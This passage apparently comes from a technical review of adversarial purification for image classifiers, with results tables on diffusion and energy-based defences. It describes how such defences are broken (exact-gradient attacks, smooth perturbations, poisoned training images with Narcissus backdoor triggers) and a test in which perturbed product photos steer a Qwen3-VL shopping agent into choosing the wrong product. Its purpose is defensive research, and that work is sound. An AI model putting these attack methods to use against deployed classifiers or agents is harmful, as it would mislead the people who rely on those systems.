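Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over more runs does not always help. When different runs require conflicting changes to the image, the average may be a poor direction for all of them. Their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to break.

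Scoring with too few runs can raise or lower the result. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system takes a majority vote. A vote over 50 runs is right about 90% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 6% of the time if each run has a 40% chance.

Both effects appear in the MEFA results. Averaging over 50 runs instead of using 1 raised the energy-based purifier's clean accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5% but lowered its accuracy under the exact-gradient attack from 8.4% to 6.1%. For the continuous diffusion purifier under the Euclidean attack, where most images survived, averaging raised robust accuracy from 70.0% to 77.6%.

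Single runs are also unreliable. Du and colleagues scored the same 60 images three times and got robust accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 runs per image, the three results were 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%. All of these are well above the 41.8% for the full set of 510 images, so the choice of images mattered more here than the purifier's randomness.

Stopping an attack at the first wrong answer can also overstate its success. Du and colleagues found that the loss at this point was much lower than later in the attack. They think this is one reason DiffAttack looked weaker when they rescored its saved images. Rescoring takes 27 seconds per image for the energy-based purifier, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

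In some settings, however, an attacker needs only one wrong answer. A spammer can submit the same picture many times until one copy gets through. DiffHammer and DiffBreak therefore also report worst-case robustness, which counts an image as broken if any of several runs gives the wrong label. An image classified correctly in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of being classified correctly ten times in a row. Kassis and colleagues found that the worst-case robustness of diffusion purifiers fell below 17.2%. This is compatible with the 41.8% in the MEFA tests, because averaging over runs protects many images that would fail at least once in ten.

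### Smooth perturbations

Kassis and colleagues then tested a majority vote over several purified copies, which protected the classifier better against ordinary attacks. They attacked it with smooth, low-frequency perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, and robust accuracy fell to about 0%. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, though two newer purifiers kept substantially more.

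Smooth changes probably work so well because natural pictures vary widely in their broad patterns of light and colour, and a denoiser leaves most of this variation in place. But this attack limits the overall change to the image, as measured by a model of human perception, rather than the change to each pixel value, so its results are not comparable with those at 8/255.

### Web pages read by AI agents

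*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purifiers on an AI agent that chooses products in a web shop. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. It sees a page with five products and has to pick the one it was asked for. The attacker tries to make the agent choose a wrong product by altering that product's photo by up to 64/255 per pixel value, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

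The first attacker did not know about the defence. Its perturbations were made against the unprotected agent and succeeded against that agent on 43 of 60 pages. A second attacker optimised perturbations through the defence itself. It used BPDA, which suits JPEG compression, for the JPEG defence and exact gradients with checkpointing for the diffusion purifiers.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
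|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, t* = 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4⁺ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

DC-4 is a diffusion purifier that adds noise up to t* = 0.4 in the parts of the page that most activate the agent's vision network, and up to 0.2 elsewhere. DC-4⁺ raises the lower level to 0.3. Lin and colleagues measured the clean losses on 200 pages but the attacks on only 60, so the 57.5% for DC-4 has a 95% interval of 45% to 70%. Even the lower end is far above the results for JPEG and plain noise.

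The noise level mattered more than where the noise was applied. Removing DC-4's map of important regions made little difference against the unaware attacker. With a single noise level for the whole page, raising t* from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy from 33.3% to 75.0%. SSNI, which estimates the noise level from the image, usually added too little noise because it treated smooth perturbations as ordinary content. On a subset of 20 pages, its accuracy fell from 45% to 30% when the attacker knew the defence.

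The attack on the diffusion purifiers was probably not at full strength. It ran for 60 steps with only two purification runs per gradient. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart, the purifier with t* = 0.2 lost another 15 points, while DC-4 lost 2.5. In a test on 10 pages, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 hardly changed accuracy, although a larger budget should make the attack easier. Lin and colleagues therefore treat their accuracy figures as upper limits.

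The results are also hard to compare with those on CIFAR-10. The attacker had a much larger pixel budget, but could alter only the photo of a wrong product and had to make the agent choose that product. The photo of the right product was unchanged, so the agent still had good evidence for the correct answer.

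## Whether purification restores the clean image

Testing a purifier against attacks measures how often it fails, but not what it does to the perturbation when it works. Researchers usually say that the purifier removes the attack, which can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of removal

The purifier may restore the clean image, or something very close to it. Yoon and colleagues describe long Langevin runs as turning attacked images into clean ones, and Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as recovering clean images.

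Purification may produce a different image of the same class, such as another picture of a cat, instead of restoring the clean image. This happens when a sampler mixes within one mode. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) describes the method of Hill and colleagues as memoryless but class-preserving. That can only be true if "memoryless" refers to mixing within a class, since a sampler with no memory of its input would lose the class too.

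The purifier may instead leave part of the perturbation in place but add so much randomness that the attacker cannot tell which perturbation will work in a given run.

For the forgetting argument to work, purification only has to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs from clean and attacked inputs. It doesn't have to restore the clean image.

### Purified images move away from the clean image

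Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, purified them with a diffusion model at t* = 0.1, and measured the Euclidean distance to the clean image before and after purification. The average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.031 to 0.316, and structural similarity to the clean image fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. These results are consistent with DiffPure's distance theorem, whose bound is several times larger than the measured distances.

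The purifier causes most of this displacement. Images with random noise of up to 8/255 ended up just as far from the originals, at 3.60. With larger noise, purification brought images closer, reducing the distance from 4.0 to 3.8 and from 16 to 9.3. A purifier that moves every image by about 3.6 can bring an image closer to the original only if the image started farther away than that, and attacks of the usual size don't move images that far.

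Yuezhang and Wei also tested whether purification brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. It did reduce the Fréchet inception distance between the two, but a smaller distance did not mean greater robustness. With a sampler that skips the noising stage, the distance grew from 0.150 at 20 steps to 0.201 at 150, while robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. DiffPure's theorem that noising brings the two distributions closer together therefore does not explain which purifiers are robust.

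### Attackers who know the noise

If purifiers do not restore the image, their robustness may come from unpredictability. To measure how much of it does, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. An attacker could get these in practice by learning the seed of the random number generator. The tests used a discrete-time diffusion purifier (DDPM) at t* = 0.1 and perturbations of up to 8/255 on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images.

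| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.4% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

An attacker who knows the noise from the noising stage can subtract it, so it no longer masks the attack. But revealing this noise lowered the purifier's robustness by only 2 points, so masking by the initial noise, the usual explanation, cannot account for most of the robustness here. The noise added during denoising mattered more, though either source alone kept the attacker from finding the best perturbation. A DDIM purifier, which adds no noise while denoising, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise.

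Yuezhang and Wei obtained similar results. Their DDPM purifier was 59.3% accurate against an attack that averaged gradients over 15 runs, but only 23.7% accurate when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. In both CIFAR-10 studies, hiding the noise from the attacker accounted for roughly 60% to 65% of the measured robustness.

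That share may be too high, because the attacks made without knowledge of the noise were not at full strength. Yuezhang and Wei's attack took steps of about 0.27/255, compared with 2/255 in the other study. Its perturbations had an average length of 1.19, closer to the 1.00 of random noise within the same limits than to the 1.74 of a full-budget attack.

A geometric model offers an explanation for the effect of hidden noise. The assumption is that, near a clean image, a perturbation fools the classifier only if its component in one particular direction exceeds a threshold. The successful directions then form a cap on a sphere. When random perturbations were gradually turned towards the adversarial direction in a test on an ordinary classifier, accuracy dropped abruptly for most images, as the model predicts.

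A random purifier moves this cap from run to run. Perturbations computed for two noise draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. Averaging gradients over 15 runs produced a perturbation with a higher similarity, 0.17, to the best perturbation for the tested run. Such an attack has only 17% of its length in the best direction, so it succeeds only on images with a low threshold.

### Compression when the noise is fixed

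Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows all the noise. Yuezhang and Wei attribute it to compression. With the noise held fixed, the purifier T is an ordinary function, and they define its compression rate for a perturbation η as

‖T(x + η) − T(x)‖ / ‖η‖

A rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of the difference between the two inputs remains after purification. The remaining difference is between the output and the purified clean image T(x), so a low rate does not mean that the output is close to x.

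Nearly all the compression comes from denoising, where the learned score pulls neighbouring images together. Noising contributes little, because adding the same noise to two images leaves their difference unchanged and the accompanying rescaling shrinks it by at most 10%.

To predict robust accuracy, Yuezhang and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image. A compression rate of 0.231 reduces an 8/255 attack to about 1.8/255, so the purifier should protect the images on which the classifier withstands a perturbation of that size. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for 100 denoising steps.

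| Sampler | Distance from the clean image | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy, noise known | Measured accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.64 | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the noising stage | 3.08 | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 2.81 | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

DDIM stayed closest to the clean image and was the least robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that purifiers work by restoring that image. Compression increased with the number of denoising steps. When DDPM went from 10 steps to 150, its compression rate fell from 0.552 to 0.201, where lower means more compressed, and its accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

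The rule seems less reliable on ImageNet. It predicts 42.2% accuracy for a DDPM purifier, but BPDA with known noise had already reduced accuracy to 29.5%. The set-ups may have differed, since clean accuracy was 73.6% in one case and 68.5% in the other. But the rule is probably optimistic in general, because it uses the average compression of random perturbations. In Yuezhang and Wei's own analysis, as in the Gaussian examples, an attacker can choose directions that the denoiser largely preserves.

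Compression fits the second meaning of removal best. For a given noise draw, purification moves the clean and attacked images to nearly the same image, which differs from both originals. Clean accuracy is about 86%, so the purified image usually has the right class.

### Whether unpredictability is real protection

Yuezhang and Wei count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the attacker knows the noise, and they call the rest gradient masking. They argue that an attack with averaged gradients is a transfer attack, because it targets the average system but evaluators score it on a single run with fresh noise.

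This criticism is fair for a system that purifies each image once, but not for the expected classifier, where the attacker and the evaluator have the same target. When Du and colleagues attacked a DDPM purifier with exact gradients and scored it over 50 runs, it kept 35.5% accuracy, compared with the 16.8% and 23.7% measured when the noise was known. The classifiers and test images differed, but the gap suggests that averaging over noise provides some real protection.

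*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a test in which the attacker knew 128 possible noise draws and used the average gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the classifier's loss much less than one made for a single known draw. This suggests that few perturbations work well against most draws, though the test used a one-step attack on 128 images, and a longer attack might do better.

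The forgetting guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation before the purifier draws its noise, so robustness against an attacker who knows the noise is the wrong test of the forgetting argument. Randomized smoothing makes the same assumption. An attacker who knew the noise would only have to fool an ordinary classifier on one noisy image, which may be easy, but the certificate for the majority vote would still hold. Conversely, an invertible purifier without noise might shrink every perturbation enough to resist an attacker who knew everything about it, without forgetting any of its input.

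However, an unpredictable output can still depend on the input. Yuezhang and Wei added random perturbations of length 1.00 to a clean image and purified the results. The outputs' average distance from their common centre was 0.24 when the purifier's noise was fixed and 3.28 when it varied. Measured by variance, the purifier's randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the perturbation did.

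This does not mean the perturbation has vanished, because the randomness is spread over 3,072 pixel values, at about 0.06 each. If the randomness were spread evenly, a remaining shift of 0.24 in one direction would be about four standard deviations, and the total variation distance between clean and attacked outputs would be about 0.96. The real spread is uneven, so this is only a rough estimate, but it is consistent with the success of the exact-gradient attacks.

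### Training the diffusion model on attacks

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also proposes Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) to improve the part of the defence that does not rely on hidden noise. ADDT fine-tunes the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise, in two alternating steps.

In one step, ADDT searches for a perturbation that makes a classifier misclassify the denoised image. In the other, it trains the diffusion model to recover the clean image despite that perturbation. Raw perturbations look unlike the noise that the model expects, so ADDT first replaces their values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order: the largest value in the perturbation becomes the largest in a Gaussian sample, and so on. It then mixes the result ε′ with ordinary Gaussian noise ε:

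√(1 − λ²) · ε + λ · ε′

The weight λ is at most 0.3 and is larger at low noise levels. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Purifier | Attack steps and runs per gradient | Before ADDT | After ADDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 20 and 10 | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 200 and 20 | 48.9% | 55.8% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 20 and 10 | 47.3% | 51.5% |
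| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 200 and 20 | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| DDPM, ImageNet | 20 and 10 | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| DDPM, ImageNet | 200 and 20 | 35.3% | 35.8% |

ADDT hardly changed clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean images alone gave no gain in robust accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 improvement comes from training on adversarial perturbations. ADDT also raised accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, which suggests that the model removes more of the perturbation. On ImageNet, the gain under the stronger attack is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,024 images.

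The same paper separately increased unpredictability by adding a random correction to the denoising steps. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 56.0% to 59.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 85.3%. With ADDT as well, robust accuracy reached 65.2%.

Fine-tuning with ADDT requires labels, a classifier and attacks, which removes part of purification's appeal. However, one fine-tuned model protected several classifiers not used in its training, so the defender does not have to repeat the fine-tuning for each. For the forgetting argument, ADDT is a compromise because it trains the purifier to discard the directions that mislead a classifier, whereas a fully mixed sampler discards everything about the input.

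### Maps of what purifiers do to a perturbation

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, looks at individual pixel values instead of whole images. It adds random noise of plus or minus 16/255 to every value, purifies the result and compares it with the purified clean image. For random purifiers, it averages each output over 10 runs. After five different noise patterns, it sorts the pixel values into three groups:

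- The purifier has suppressed the noise if the output never changes by more than 2/255.
- It has redirected the noise if the output always changes by more than that in the same direction, even though the added noise had both signs.
- The value is still sensitive in all other cases, and an attacker may be able to use it.

The maps cover filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers. The paper concludes that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation, and more often redirect it than suppress it completely. Stronger purifiers leave fewer sensitive values.

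The evidence comes from inspecting the maps by eye, without percentages, and the noise was random rather than adversarial. For diffusion purifiers, the measurement may also produce part of the pattern. Yuezhang and Wei's ImageNet distances correspond to a change of roughly 10/255 per pixel value, and this change is probably mostly random. Averaging 10 runs would reduce it only to about 3/255, still above the threshold.

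All five comparisons also use the same average for the purified clean image, so an error in that average shifts all five differences in the same direction. Even if the added noise had no effect, the five differences would have the same sign for about a third of pixel values, though not all would exceed the threshold.

If the redirection is real, it amounts to partial forgetting. When the output moves the same way for positive and negative noise, the sign of the noise cannot be recovered from it, so an attacker cannot steer the output by choosing the sign. The attacked output can still be distinguished from the clean one, which shows that someone disturbed the image.

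### The distance curves in PureGen

In *PureGen* (2024), Bhat, Jiang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Yuezhang and Wei. They purify poisoned training images with an energy-based model or a diffusion model, and report that after about 150 Langevin steps or 75 diffusion steps, the purified image is closer to the clean image than to the poisoned one.

Bhat and colleagues test whether the purified image is closer to the clean image or the poisoned one, while Yuezhang and Wei test whether the attacked image or the purified one is closer to the clean image. Both results can hold for the same image because the two studies compare different distances.

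Suppose a poison has a length of 1.74, and the purifier leaves 40% of it while moving the image by 3.5 in unrelated directions. The purified image is then slightly nearer to the clean image, at a distance of 3.57, than to the poisoned one, at 3.65. But the poisoned image was only 1.74 from the clean image, so purification has roughly doubled the distance.

The purified image is closer to the clean image than to the poisoned one whenever less than half of the poison remains along the poison's original direction, no matter how far the purifier has moved the image in other directions. The crossing point in PureGen is therefore evidence that the purifier has weakened the poison, but nearly half of the poison could remain.

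Another pair of curves gives more direct evidence about whether the sampler forgets the poison. Bhat and colleagues purified the clean and poisoned versions of each image and measured how far each result was from the clean original. The two distances converged as the runs grew longer. A sampler that forgets the poison must produce this convergence, but the convergence does not prove forgetting, because two images can be equally far from the original in different directions.

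A stricter test would be to train a classifier to tell purified clean images from purified poisoned ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy above 50% on new images would show that the purifier had left a detectable trace of the poison. A network trained on a purified dataset can likewise learn any remaining pattern that helps it predict the labels.

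## Removing poisons from training data

An attacker who poisons training data usually has to release the poisons before the purifier runs, and so cannot know the purifier's noise or try again after a failure. The forgetting guarantee assumes this situation. A dataset also needs to be purified only once, and any number of classifiers can then be trained on it. PureGen (Bhat et al.) purified the CIFAR-10 training set in about 15 minutes with an EBM and 70 minutes with a diffusion model, while training one classifier on the same hardware took about an hour.

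A purifier's mistakes also do less harm in training data than at test time. If purification turns a test image of a cat into a dog, the system gets that image wrong. If it turns 10% of the cats in a training set into other animals, most images that look like cats still have the label "cat", so a classifier can learn the right rule, though probably a little less well.

Training combines evidence from many images, which helps the attacker. Suppose purification reduces a trigger to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations of the purifier's noise. For one image, the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned outputs is 0.04. If the attacker puts the trigger in 500 images, the dataset as a whole shifts by 0.1 × √500 = 2.2 standard deviations, and the distance rises to 0.74. A network doesn't detect such shifts perfectly, but training does pick up patterns that recur with the same label.

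### Mixing fully within a class

Purification changes each image but keeps its label. A fully mixed sampler would replace each image with a random one unrelated to that label, so a network trained on the result could do no better than chance.

A defender who has the labels can avoid this by sampling from p(x | y), the density of images of class y. Write P_{x,y} for the distribution of the output when the purifier starts from image x with label y. The forgetting bound becomes

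TV(P_{x,y}, P_{x+δ,y}) ≤ TV(P_{x,y}, p(· | y)) + TV(p(· | y), P_{x+δ,y})

Both terms on the right can shrink to zero without erasing the class, because the label supplies it. A test-time purifier has no label to use, because the system has yet to predict it.

Full mixing within the labelled class would even fix mislabelled examples. If an attacker has labelled a stop sign "speed limit", the sampler would replace the picture with one of a speed limit sign, which fits the label. A shorter run may leave the stop sign in place with its false label, so the defender needs to be able to trust the labels.

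The drawback is that the classifier learns only from synthetic images, so any detail that the generative model misses is lost. The generative model also needs clean, labelled images of the same classes, and a defender with enough of those could train the classifier on them directly. Training the generative model on the poisoned data would not work. If an attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 and puts all 500 poisons in one class of 5,000 images, an accurate model of that class will reproduce the trigger in about a tenth of its samples.

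Class-conditional sampling therefore looks most useful for medium-length runs, where the label would let the sampler mix further without leaving the class. PureGen did not test this, because its purifiers do not use labels, but it did test further mixing without them. In one series of tests, each round of purification combined 100 Langevin steps with 75 diffusion steps. Going from two rounds to nine reduced poison success from 5.8% to 3.8%, but also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 86.9% to 80.3%. Conditioning on the label could prevent the drop in accuracy caused by images changing class, but not the drop caused by lost detail.

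### PureGen against targeted poisons

Bhat and colleagues tested PureGen against three attacks that leave the labels correct:

- Narcissus is a triggered backdoor. For a chosen class, it finds a faint pattern covering the whole image that a network strongly associates with that class, then adds the pattern to some of the class's training images. At test time, the same pattern on any other image pulls the answer towards that class.
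- Gradient matching needs no trigger. It alters images so that training on them changes the network in the same way as training on one target image with a wrong label.
- Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target image with poisons in the network's feature space, so that the target takes on their label.

For gradient matching, the attacker chooses perturbations δ_i so that the two sides of this relation point in nearly the same direction:

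∇L(F(x_target), y_wrong) ∝ Σ ∇L(F(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights. Lowering the loss on the correctly labelled poisons then also lowers the loss for the wrong answer on the target.

PureGen purifies every training image because the defender does not know which ones are poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, it used either 150 Langevin steps with an EBM or 75 steps of noising and denoising with a diffusion model. Both models were trained on 70,000 ImageNet pictures from CINIC-10 and no CIFAR-10 images. The diffusion model was trained on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, so it could not generate realistic pictures from scratch, but it purified better than a model trained on all 1,000. Against a stronger form of Narcissus, poison success was 4.4% after 125 steps with this model, compared with 6.4% for the model trained on all levels.

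The table below shows results with 1% of the training images poisoned by perturbations of up to 8/255. For Narcissus, poison success is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the attacker's class, averaged over ten choices of that class. For gradient matching, it is the share of 100 target images that the network misclassifies as the attacker intended.

| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Gradient matching: clean accuracy | Narcissus: average success | Narcissus: worst class | Narcissus: clean accuracy |
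|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% | 44.0% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% | 91.7% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 91.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 2% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 92.9% |
| PureGen, EBM | 1% | 93.0% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 92.9% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.9% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 91.0% |

The 1.4% could not fall much lower. A network that is 93% accurate misclassifies 7% of images even without poisoning, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class gets about 0.8% of images.

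When Bullseye Polytope poisoned 10% of the images used to fine-tune a network, both versions of PureGen cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 0%, as did JPEG compression.

### What a generative model adds to JPEG compression

On CIFAR-10, the generative models offer almost no advantage over JPEG compression. JPEG at quality 75 is as accurate as the EBM, and their poison success rates differ by one target image in 100 for gradient matching and 0.4 percentage points for Narcissus. Bhat and colleagues note that JPEG often beat the specialised defences published before theirs. Their headline poison success rates for JPEG, 0% for gradient matching and 1.8% for Narcissus, come from different quality settings, but a single setting of 50 does about as well against both.

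The generative models have a clearer advantage over JPEG on CINIC-10. Narcissus succeeded an average of 62.1% of the time without a defence, 18.9% with JPEG, 7.7% with the EBM and 4.8% with the diffusion model. In the worst class, the trigger still worked on 92.1% of images with JPEG, 29.5% with the EBM and 7.7% with the diffusion model. Clean accuracy was 81.1% for JPEG, 82.4% for the EBM and 79.4% for the diffusion model, so only the EBM improved on JPEG in both accuracy and protection against the poison.

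JPEG may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison because the team reused the quality setting that had worked best on CIFAR-10. Raising the quality from 75 to 85 there increased Narcissus's success against the worst class from 4.1% to 43.4%. Stronger compression might have stopped the attack on CINIC-10 too, with some loss of accuracy.

On datasets with more classes, the EBM's main benefit is that it damages the images less. In a test of Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-100, JPEG cut the attack's success from 98% to 8% and the EBM cut it to 6%, but clean accuracy was 50.4% with JPEG and 65.0% with the EBM, compared with 70.1% for the undefended network. On Tiny ImageNet, the EBM again kept more accuracy than JPEG (63.3% against 60.0%) and reduced gradient matching's success to 2%, compared with 10% for JPEG. The diffusion model stopped gradient matching entirely on Tiny ImageNet, but accuracy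 fell to 50.5%.

### Why such short runs can be enough

The forgetting argument does not explain these results. In the Gaussian example with κ = 100, 47% of a perturbation remains after 150 Langevin steps. The noise added in 75 diffusion steps is about four times as large as an 8/255 change to each pixel value, but a full-budget perturbation still shifts the noised image by more than 13 standard deviations. In either case, an observer who knew the poison could easily recognise it.

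A purifier may only need to make a poison less useful to the network than the image's real features, even if the poison remains detectable. For the poison to work, the network must learn the weakened pattern even though the real features already predict the label well. The trigger must also be strong enough to override those features at test time.

The purifier's training data mattered less here than in the test-time attacks by Du and colleagues, where a diffusion model trained on pictures of food gave little protection. A PureGen diffusion model trained on food pictures held Narcissus's success rate to 1.7%, with 88.4% accuracy on clean images, and a public model trained on anime pictures held it to 1.5%, with 90.9% accuracy. However, Du and colleagues optimised each perturbation against the purifier, whereas the Narcissus poisons were made without it.

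### More poisons, poisoned purifiers and attackers who plan ahead

PureGen is much less effective when the attacker poisons 10% of the training set with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table shows the Narcissus attack's average success in harder settings.

| Defence | 10% of images, 8/255 | 1% of images, 16/255 | 10% of images, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| Best other defence | 17.0% | 11.9% | 71.3% |
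| PureGen, EBM | 52.5% | 7.4% | 77.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 6.4% | 5.2% | 69.4% |
| Five rounds of both | 3.8% | 5.0% | 53.8% |

Poisoning 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 puts the trigger in every image of the target class, so any trace that remains after purification predicts the label perfectly. Compared with poisoning 1% at 8/255, the attacker also has ten times as many copies of a trigger twice as strong. If the purifier leaves the same share of the trigger in both cases, the total shift in the dataset is 2 × √10, or about 6, times as large.

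The best combination alternated 10 Langevin steps with 50 diffusion steps, repeating the cycle five times. Bhat and colleagues found such settings through an extensive search on Narcissus poisons, so a defender facing an unknown attack should expect worse results.

They also trained purifiers on images that contained Narcissus triggers for all ten classes. Against poisons of 8/255, average attack success stayed between 1.3% and 1.7%. Success was much higher only when an EBM trained on triggers of 16/255 was used against poisons of the same strength, averaging 17.7% and reaching 44.2% for the worst class. This would be expected if the EBM had learned the triggers as part of ordinary images, because sampling would then tend to leave them in place. The diffusion models still stopped the poisons, but clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% at 8/255 and from 90.3% to 83.7% at 16/255.

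In another test, the attacker knew about the EBM and took gradients through 50 of its steps while making the poisons. The attacker could include the EBM when training the surrogate network, when optimising the trigger, or both. PureGen limited the success rate of all these poisons to between 1.1% and 1.6%.

This test is weaker than the exact-gradient attacks on test-time purifiers. It covered three of the ten classes and used a run one third as long as the real defence's. When the attacker included the EBM in both stages, the poisons worked 3.0% of the time against an undefended network, compared with 31.0% for ordinary Narcissus. The optimisation evidently failed to find a good trigger, so its failure against PureGen is poor evidence that no such trigger exists.

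### One pass through a codebook

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sampler with a network that compresses and rebuilds each image in a single pass. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, called the codebook. A decoder rebuilds the image from these 64 codebook vectors. A second network, trained to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, pushes the decoder to produce sharp images.

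The codebook can erase a perturbation completely without any randomness. The 64 choices contain at most 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the uncompressed image. If the poison does not change any of the choices, the clean and poisoned images produce the same output, and the total variation distance is 0. If it changes even one, the outputs normally differ and the distance is 1. An attacker who knows the codebook could search for perturbations that change the choices, and Branch and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

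Their results on CIFAR-10 are at least as good as PureGen's. The attack success rate was 0% for gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope and 1.6% for Narcissus. Clean accuracy under Narcissus was 94.6%, almost the same as without a defence. The purifier had learned from the poisoned dataset itself and ran more than 50 times faster than the iterative methods. A codebook of only 64 vectors stopped nearly all the poisons, and larger codebooks mainly improved image quality.

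PureVQ-GAN also purifies test images, so it can weaken the trigger during both training and testing. PureGen purifies only the training data, so the comparison between the two on Narcissus is uneven.

The paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, which is hard to reconcile with this account. That ratio means a typical error of less than 2.6/255 per pixel value. If the error is measured against a poisoned input, the output must still contain most of an 8/255 trigger. If it is measured against the clean image, the decoder has rebuilt the image almost perfectly from 576 bits, which suggests that this large network may have memorised much of its training set.

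### Poisons that prevent learning

Poisons that stop a network from learning usually affect every image in the dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) applied the DiffPure procedure to such data in *The Devil's Advocate*. Their method, AVATAR, adds noise to each training image for 100 of 1,000 diffusion steps, removes the noise with a diffusion model and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The last column shows results using a diffusion model trained on images that already contained adversarial poisons.

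| Training data | No defence | JPEG | AVATAR | AVATAR, poisoned diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 85.0% | 90.2% | – |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.9% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Adversarial examples used as poisons | 7.9% | 83.4% | 90.7% | 35.1% |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 11.5% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 75.6% |
| A simple pattern for each class | 10.8% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% |

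For the first two poisons, AVATAR's accuracy is about the same as on purified clean data, so the poison no longer has an effect and the remaining damage comes from purification. JPEG also removes most of the effect of these poisons, but it damages the images more. As with PureGen, much of the benefit of a generative model is better image quality. The poisoned diffusion model did worst against the kind of poison it was trained on, much as PureGen's EBM did at 16/255.

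AVATAR was less reliable on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, training on clean data gave 80.1% accuracy. One poison, designed to survive adversarial training, reduced this to 13.3%, and AVATAR raised it only to 39.8%.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the purified and clean images, and conclude that invisible perturbations cannot protect data. The theorem requires more noise for a larger perturbation δ, but δ enters only through the logarithm of 2‖δ‖² + 4d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, the first term is about 24 and the second is 12,288, so the perturbation hardly changes the required noise. At every noise level that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the bound allows a typical error of at least 2.4 per pixel value. Pixel values range only from −1 to 1, so the bound is too loose to support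 the conclusion, which rests on the experiments instead.

### Purifying with few or no clean images

AVATAR needs a diffusion model trained on suitable clean images, which a defender may not have. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one on a clean set only 4% as large as CIFAR-10's training set, repeating the images to enlarge it. They justify adding noise with a theorem that is essentially DiffPure's first theorem applied to poisoned and clean training images. It has the same weakness, which is that the noise also brings different classes together. Their theorem assumes that the poisons are small, but the proof never uses this assumption, so the theorem also covers poisons that filter the whole image without a size limit. They say ECLIPSE is not very effective against such poisons.

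Noise removed some poisons much more easily than others. With the diffusion stage alone, accuracy reached 86.6% for adversarial examples used as poisons but only 27.5% for error-minimising noise, which changes the image more smoothly. The team therefore added two simple steps after purification: turning 40% of the images grey and adding a little more noise to all of them. This raised average accuracy over eight poisons from 60.2% to 83.8%. The two steps without diffusion reached 70.5%, which was higher than the small diffusion model achieved alone.

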